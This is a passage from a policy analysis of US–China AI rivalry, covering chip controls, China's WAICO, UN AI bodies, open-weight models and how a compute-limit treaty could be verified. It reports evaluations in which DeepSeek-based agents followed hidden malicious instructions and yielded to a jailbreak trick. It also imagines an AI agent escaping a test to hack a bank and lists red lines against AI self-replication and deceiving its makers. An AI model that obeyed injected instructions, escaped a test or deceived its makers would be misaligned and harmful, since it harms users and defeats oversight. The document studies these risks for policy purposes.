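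WAICO's day-to-day work is much less clear. A month after the signing, Thome (2026) wrote in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that little was known about it. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He of the Canadian think tank CIGI says he expects China to pay for much of WAICO's work. He thinks the organization may become a coalition around China, concerned with development, infrastructure and resistance to Western technology controls.

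WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution for AI, but the one it founded is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

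Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that Beijing's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had little success. She considers this offer more attractive than most, because developing countries can't afford the leading American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in making. But in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she says she will stay unconvinced until a broader range of countries joins. The signatures of late July only partly meet that condition, since several came from governments already close to Beijing.

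### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society, who serve for three years and publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel reviews existing research and may not recommend particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments, companies and others compare experience. Neither body can bind a government, and neither covers military AI.

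The UN General Assembly had created the AI panel and the dialogue without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote to appoint the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 70 members did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called both the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

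China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that South Korea joined. The Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies are essential to the chip controls, therefore disagreed with the United States about the panel. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it included a Russian member whom Ukraine linked to a state-owned bank.

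The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The panel presented its first report, written in three months. Speakers focused on unequal access, children's safety and human rights. The chairs then published a summary of where views converged, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027, Xinhua reports.

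China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty at the UN Global Dialogue, saying that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). His words could easily have reminded delegates of BIS's warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

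Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel who heads a Shanghai research institute, told the meeting that developing countries lack the means to test and audit AI systems, and that open-source models suit their local needs. He is right about the lack of means, but his argument for open-source models also favours Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models.

China gives up little by supporting the two UN bodies, since neither can restrict its developers or inspect its data centres. Its support also makes the United States look isolated. The United States rejects global governance of AI on principle, so its objection is consistent, but it leaves China to speak about fairness at meetings where most delegates come from countries without advanced chips.

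### Open-weight models as diplomacy

Chatham House points out that China's speeches would persuade fewer governments if it had nothing to offer them. Just before the 2026 conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, one of the world's best models. Delegates heard about equal access that same week, and the model became free to download soon afterwards.

Releasing models with open weights suits China because it is short of chips. The developer of a closed model has to supply the computing power to run it, but a company in Nairobi that downloads an open model finds its own. China can therefore spread its models without using its scarce chips to run them. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which also reassures governments that have watched Washington grant and withdraw chip licences.

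Alibaba's Qwen models had nearly a billion cumulative downloads by August 2026, according to the *South China Morning Post*, which Chatham House cites. Downloads are an unreliable measure of adoption, because one developer's automated tests can download the same model hundreds of times, while a popular service may download it once and serve millions of people.

Microsoft estimated actual use in a January 2026 report on AI adoption, putting DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 in Cuba and 43 in Russia, where American services are restricted or absent. Its shares of about 18 per cent in Ethiopia and 17 in Zimbabwe are more interesting because American companies could compete there. Microsoft estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions did, and attributed this to its free chatbot and to promotion by partners such as Huawei. Microsoft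 sells competing products, so it has some interest in raising concern about DeepSeek's spread, but its figures are still better evidence of use than download counts.

American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The investor Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of the start-ups he saw using open models used Chinese ones. He explained that only 20 to 30 per cent used open models at all, so 16 to 24 per cent of the start-ups he saw used Chinese models, although the 80 per cent figure is often quoted as if it covered all start-ups. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers'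 requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of the traffic in the year to late 2025 and approached 30 per cent in some weeks. These figures probably overstate the Chinese share in American business generally, because OpenRouter's customers like to experiment and large companies often buy directly from developers.

### Security and censorship

The risks depend on how someone uses the model. DeepSeek's own app sends users' conversations to servers in China, where the authorities can demand them. For this reason, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted the app on government devices in early 2025. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't send anything to China.

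The September 2025 evaluation by the US government's testers at CAISI found DeepSeek's models less secure than leading American ones, as well as behind on cost and performance. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. When the testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives. Their weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests on them.

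That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 per cent of the programs DeepSeek's R1 wrote for ordinary requests had serious security flaws, compared with 27 per cent when the request said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had planned this. It thought it more likely that training the model to treat some topics as sensitive had damaged its behaviour in unexpected ways. Users can retrain open models to remove censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with R1, but they can't fix a flaw like this one unless they know about it.

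A Chinese model that evades questions about Tiananmen Square may still be the best one that a poor country's agriculture ministry can afford. Hijacking is a greater concern for a power company that lets the model run software. American officials tend to group censorship and hijacking together. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, proposed to bar federal agencies from using AI made in China and three other countries, even on the agencies' own servers.

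Beijing may itself restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' best models, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Chatham House. One view is that China favours openness while it is catching up and would have more reason to protect its models if it took the lead. Schaefer adds that training costs push companies towards charging for their models, and that models become more dangerous to release as they become more capable. If Beijing restricted access to its own models, it would struggle to keep describing chip controls as a denial of equal rights.

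### The American offer

The Trump administration does not accept that it is denying AI to the world. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days before China's, proposes exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan argues that these countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand. It also objects that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

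An executive order issued the same day set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications in areas such as health or farming. The Commerce Department selects packages to promote, and federal agencies can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme also has a strategic purpose, since a country that bought a full package would have little room for Huawei or Qwen.

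The State Department is also building a coalition to secure the supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. In December 2025 it launched the Pax Silica declaration. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. To Beijing this looks like one of the "exclusive groups" that China's 2023 initiative opposed, while Washington sees it as a way for partners to protect themselves against China, which cut off magnet supplies in 2025.

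American officials defend this approach as respect for sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned other governments against cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian states. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed drawing ideological lines.

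The United States and China can still sign the same document if it requires little of them. Both were among 86 countries that endorsed the declaration from India's February 2026 AI summit. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

### What each side can deliver

China's promises look modest compared with its rhetoric. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, or about eight places per country a year if divided among some 130 countries. He also promised a weather-warning system for 30 countries and centres for applying AI with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A plan that Chinese ministries issued the same day includes better access to computing power (Shanghai Municipal Government's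 *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026), but Xi did not pledge any chips in his speech.

China had few AI chips to pledge to other countries. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only small numbers of older Ascend chips. That November the US Commerce Department authorised two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. If each GB300 counts as one B300, the two licences together cover as much rated computing power as 350,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei could build fewer than that in a year using only Chinese-made memory.

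The shortage also limits how useful open-weight models are to poor countries. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing them takes ten to twenty H200s, depending on how far the user compresses them. At about $27,000 a chip, that costs $270,000 to $540,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly says that openness doesn't hurt his business because downloading a model is easy but running it well and cheaply is hard. Small Qwen models that run on one graphics card are more useful to most people, but they are far less capable than frontier models.

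People in third countries often run Chinese models on American chips. The American programme can supply the hardware, but at a price Gulf monarchies can afford more easily than Ethiopia can, and with conditions on who may use it. China can supply good models at almost no cost, along with training and telecoms equipment. Its offer would be much stronger if Huawei could export Ascend systems in large numbers.

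### Third countries between two suppliers

Some governments work with both sides, including by taking chips from one and models from the other. In September 2025 a university in the United Arab Emirates released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. The UAE signed Pax Silica in January 2026. Singapore has also signed, and its national programme for Southeast Asian languages switched one of its models from Meta's Llama to Qwen in November 2025. Kazakhstan's government announced a $2 billion agreement for Nvidia chips, and eight months later its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in founding WAICO.

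Members also describe WAICO in practical terms. Ethiopia's innovation ministry presented membership as a way to strengthen partnerships and the country's digital sector (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). The ministry did not present joining as a choice of China over the United States.

The American licensing rule of November 2026 affects several of the countries that have hedged most. Of the five it singles out, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records that Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference. Singapore is the only one of the five in Pax Silica. The four Southeast Asian countries are obvious places to look for smuggling, so the overlap with WAICO may be a coincidence, but it will still help Beijing's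 argument about coercion.

Malaysia and Singapore can also complain that cooperating with the United States didn't spare them. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or re-export American AI chips. Two months earlier, a deputy minister had announced a national project using Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used Singapore to deceive their suppliers. It also prosecuted three men over servers that had gone to Malaysia. American officials could answer that smuggling continued despite these measures.

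Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have smaller AI industries and more future investment to lose. ByteDance's TikTok, for example, has planned a large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará. Under the new rule, such projects need American permission for their best chips, and Huawei can't yet offer a replacement on the same scale, so these countries have good reason both to resent the rule and to comply with it.

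### Did the controls push China towards multilateralism?

China was active in international AI governance before the US chip controls of October 2022, so the controls are unlikely to explain why it first became involved. China's government recognised the importance of standards and regulation in its first national AI plan, in July 2017. In April 2018 Beijing hosted the first meeting of the international committee that writes AI standards for ISO and the IEC, two of the world's main standards bodies. That September Xi sent a letter to the first World AI Conference, calling on countries to deepen cooperation on AI's legal, ethical and security problems, as Thome recounts. By 2019 Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Most of this also came before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019.

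After 2022, China's leaders spoke less of AI as a shared opportunity and more of monopolies, exclusive groups and the right to develop. They addressed developing countries more directly and founded an organisation made up mostly of those countries. The chip controls are the most likely source of their language about supply chains, which closely resembles the foreign ministry's complaints about chips.

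Other events of the same period could explain the rest. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put AI on governments' agendas. The G7, a group of rich democracies, began writing its own AI code without China in May 2023, so "exclusive groups" may refer to the G7 as much as to chip alliances. Chinese models became good enough to offer abroad only around the end of 2024. The Trump administration's hostility to UN work on AI left an opening that China would have had reason to fill even without US chip controls.

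## What the chip dispute means for agreements on AI risk

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI itself. By early December 2026, their agreements consisted of one sentence about nuclear weapons, a government dialogue that began in September, and a planned channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of these limits what a developer in either country may build.

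### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Geopolitechs, which translated China's account, reports that the participants included the US Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls.

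The two delegations wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the foreign ministry's North America department led China's team and Beijing treated the talks much like earlier ones on climate, as a way to steady the whole relationship. The American side cared more about national security and governing the technology. Afterwards, Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American "restrictions and suppression". The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

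In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States had already made it in 2022, but China had not. The commitment covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI in early-warning systems or war planning. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept.

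The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing that May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first meeting took place in September, as part of the regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The incident channel followed at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month.

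### What is on paper

The American and Chinese texts from September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

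The accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November differ much more. The table sets the American and Chinese versions side by side.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue (September) | On "risks and benefits related to SI", next exchange by November | On "risks and benefits related to AI", next exchange in November | Published by both |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Published by both |
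| Testing of models (November) | Bessent expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release | Absent | Speech before the summit |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks | Trump's remark; Chinese summary of Xi's words |
| Military AI (November) | Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control | Bessent's remark; Chinese summary of Xi's words |

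The claim that the US and China agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), he added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI, but the only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm goods and energy as fields for closer cooperation.

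AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC in at least two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

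The incident channel has a clearer purpose. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese bank's computers, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments that deeply mistrust each other could easily misread such an incident as deliberate escalation. But the two governments haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). One side might also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

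### Could the controls help or hurt an agreement?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the best-known argument that the controls help. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he proposes denying autocracies chips for a few years to give democracies a "buffer" in which to build powerful AI more carefully. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a company can hold back a model for three months of safety tests and still be ahead of its rivals. The controls might also give Washington leverage if it offered to relax them in return for Chinese commitments on safety.

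The buffer provided by the American lead seems to be months long, however, and someone has to choose to use it. Anthropic did so when it held back Mythos Preview, but no law requires its competitors to do the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that American companies needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington has used chip controls as leverage, relaxing them to obtain rare earths, but no published deal has exchanged chips for a commitment on AI risk.

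Others think the controls damage the trust that an agreement needs. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who now works on AI at Tsinghua, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hurting efforts to manage the risks together. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo had made a similar case in *MIT Technology Review* the month before. China would have concrete grounds for suspicion if, for example, Washington proposed that nobody train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under that, while Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is more than six times as much. China would be promising not to do what American companies had already done, at the request of the government that was withholding chips from it.

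Still, the Chinese scholars who study these talks don't generally ask for the controls to end before the two sides talk. Tsinghua CISS argues for keeping channels open "even during periods of broader strategic competition". Fudan CGAIG, an institute in Shanghai, analysed the chip controls and the AI dialogue together after the May summit and saw both governments looking for a manageable way to keep talking. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives the most direct American advice, which is to leave export controls out of the dialogue, keeping it a modest exchange of technical practice on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse for weapons. China's commerce ministry has instead placed the dialogue within the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs or magnets could stop it too.

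If governments ever agree to limit AI, chips are the natural thing to inspect for compliance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that chips are countable, that big data centres are hard to hide and that few companies can make the parts. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied for free.

The controls have mixed effects on how easily an agreement could be verified. Limits on chipmaking equipment and memory keep the industry concentrated, so there are fewer factories to watch. But limits on finished chips push Chinese companies towards smugglers and Huawei, whose chips are harder for outsiders to count. Someone who cared only about verification might therefore want strict controls on equipment and looser ones on finished chips that can be tracked.

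### Did new controls stop the talks?

If controls destroyed trust quickly, talks on AI should have stopped soon after each new one. Mostly they did not.

| New US measure | Next US–China step on AI risk | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Biden and Xi agree on expert talks, 15 November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Licences to supply Huawei revoked, 7 May 2024 | Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | 1 week |
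| Controls on high-bandwidth memory, 2 December 2024 | Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | 17 months |
| Statement on foreign subsidiaries, 31 May 2026 | First round of the dialogue, September 2026 | Over 3 months |
| Remote-access rule, announced 16 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

The long gap in talks after December 2024 is consistent with the theory that controls destroy trust, but there are other good explanations. Trump took office seven weeks later with little interest in AI safety, and a tariff war followed. The talks also resumed while most of the controls were still in force. Disputes over Taiwan have more clearly stopped talks, since China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

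The November 2026 rule was a harder test because it took effect on the day of the summit. Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences while working on shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

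But these agreements required little of either government. A warning channel doesn't require them to reveal secrets or give up chips, and China has reasons to keep talking that have little to do with AI. The record is therefore good evidence that controls and talks can coexist, but much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would admit inspectors to its data centres while Washington restricts the chips that go into them. The record doesn't support the leverage argument either, since China joined the talks without winning any published relaxation of the controls.

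### Checking an agreement through chips

A simple rule might bar anyone from training a model with more than 10^25 operations unless both governments have reviewed its safety. To check compliance, inspectors would have to count the chips, find them and learn what the large clusters are doing.

**Counting.** Chip factories and packaging plants record how many processors they finish, and memory makers record how many stacks they ship. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips that owners declare. A developer could break the limit in a year with roughly 800 H100s, and the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. To rule out a secret run by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for all but about one chip in 20,000, which no inventory is likely to achieve. But a secret project would need more computing than the final run alone, because developers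 first test many smaller models.

Timing a chip's replies to messages can show roughly where it is, a method also proposed for catching smugglers. Satellite images and electricity records can help find large sites, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling. But 6,600 H100s could finish the forbidden training run in about six weeks while drawing about nine megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

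**Confirming what a cluster does.** Inspectors could distinguish training from inference by the traffic between groups of chips. A copy of a large model fits on about a hundred linked chips, and serving users requires little but text to go in and out of that group. In training, all the groups must keep combining their updates. A full set of updates for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 3.2 terabytes. If a sealed device limited each group's outside connection to 10 megabytes a second, sending that set would take 3.7 days. Google DeepMind researchers have found a way to train with about 500 times less communication, which would reduce the average to 11 minutes a step, but a run of 20,000 steps would still spend about five months on communication.

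Inspectors could check permitted training against the operator's records. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the operator regularly saves the model's parameters and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the parameters, but it makes later changes detectable. Inspectors then pick random segments of the run and repeat them on a computer both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, checking 60 would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60). The repeat has to match the original, so it helps if the chips give identical results each time, which Meituan's engineers achieved on Chinese hardware.

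Inspectors can check inference in a similar way. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) repeats a model's calculations to test whether its answers came from the declared parameters, allowing for harmless differences in rounding. It could detect a more heavily compressed copy of the model from about 300 tokens of output.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, and three layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. The researchers also warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attack.

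Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but its chips spend most of their time generating answers, so it looks much like inference and can tolerate slow links. As developers move more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, a rule that relies on telling training from inference becomes less effective.

### Ascend, smuggled chips and cheaper training

If China's AI clusters run on Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia's security features can't be used to check them, and the chips' production records are in Chinese factories. Outsiders' estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from at most 200,000 chips to about 800,000. That difference equals roughly 450,000 H100s in computing speed, hundreds of times what a secret training run would need. An agreement would therefore require Beijing to disclose its chip factories' production records.

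Even so, China's use of its own chips may matter less than it seems. It mostly rules out enforcing a treaty through chip features that Nvidia controls, which China would probably have rejected anyway, since Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Washington would not trust features controlled by Huawei. Devices attached to the cables and repeat calculations on a jointly built computer work with either company's chips, though engineers would have to adapt them to each.

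The controls have given Chinese companies a reason to hide smuggled chips, which are the ones an inspector would most need to see. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these chips are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. If Beijing declared them, it would confirm that Chinese companies had broken American law on a large scale, and the owners could lose access to future chips. Any serious count would probably have to begin with an amnesty.

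More efficient training could do the most to weaken a limit on training compute over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 6 × 10^23 in 32 months. Training it in a year would then take about 50 H100s instead of 800. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would soon have to inspect university laboratories to enforce it.

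The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, accepts this consequence. Its draft treaty of November 2025 bans training above 10^24 operations; DeepSeek's V3 used about three times that much. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s and restrict research into more efficient methods. Few governments would agree to so much, but a lasting limit on compute involves measures like these.

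### The limits proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit based on what models can do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each successive limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

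Perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the geometric mean is about 0.35 and the perplexity is about 2.8. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

This limit would not depend on counting chips, so neither smuggling nor more efficient training would get a Chinese developer around it. Many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so outsiders could measure those models without permission. Unreleased models would be harder to measure, because the developer would have to give its model to whoever held the test text, or receive the text and promise not to train on it. The choice of text also matters, since a model trained mostly on Chinese would look less capable if tested on English text. Comparing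 models that split text into tokens of different sizes would require a common unit, such as prediction error per character.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan released his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. All three objections apply to Chinese developers. DeepSeek's R1 gained most of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, and distillation can add skills without a matching improvement in predicting ordinary text.

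The limits would barely affect Chinese companies at first, because they are months behind and would reach each limit later. They could catch up while American companies were proving their safeguards, so American companies would have little reason to wait unless Chinese ones had to stop at the same point. The demand for safeguards would affect China more. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, so a developer that publishes its model's weights can't show that its safeguards will last. Above some level, the proposal would probably require China to give up open weights, its most attractive offer to other countries.

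Chinese developers have made safety promises before. Zhipu signed the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic commitments that December. Beijing could make a limit binding more easily than Washington could, since it already requires developers to register public chatbots with the internet regulator. It would be more likely to do so if the proposal came from a government or a group that included Chinese scientists than if it came from two American companies, one of which campaigns for chip controls.

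### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments, partly because their agreements aren't binding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. They called for joint research on verification in Venice that September, and for red lines with compliance that others could check in Shanghai in July 2025.

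More than a hundred researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025, a list of priorities for safety research. The *Consensus* argued that even competitors gain from sharing some of this work, much as rival aircraft makers do when they share information about accidents.

Other meetings deal with security and trade. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have discussed AI in warfare since 2019 and have worked on common definitions, which are useful when one government writes "SI" and the other "AI". Tsinghua CISS considers such meetings a supplement to official talks and a place for scholars and retired officers to build a consensus that governments can use later. The National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese delegations at an October 2025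 dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses risks no country can handle alone, and saw high-level negotiation as a possible way forward on tariffs, rare earths and the Entity List.

It is difficult to show that any of this changed policy. The 2024 nuclear statement resembles ideas scholars had discussed for years, but officials had their own reasons for making it. The scientists have so far produced principles and research agendas, but verifying an agreement requires equipment that both sides have tested by trying to defeat it. American and Chinese engineers could start by building a monitoring device together for a few dozen older chips, then competing to defeat it. Under the current controls, the American engineers might need an export licence to take part.
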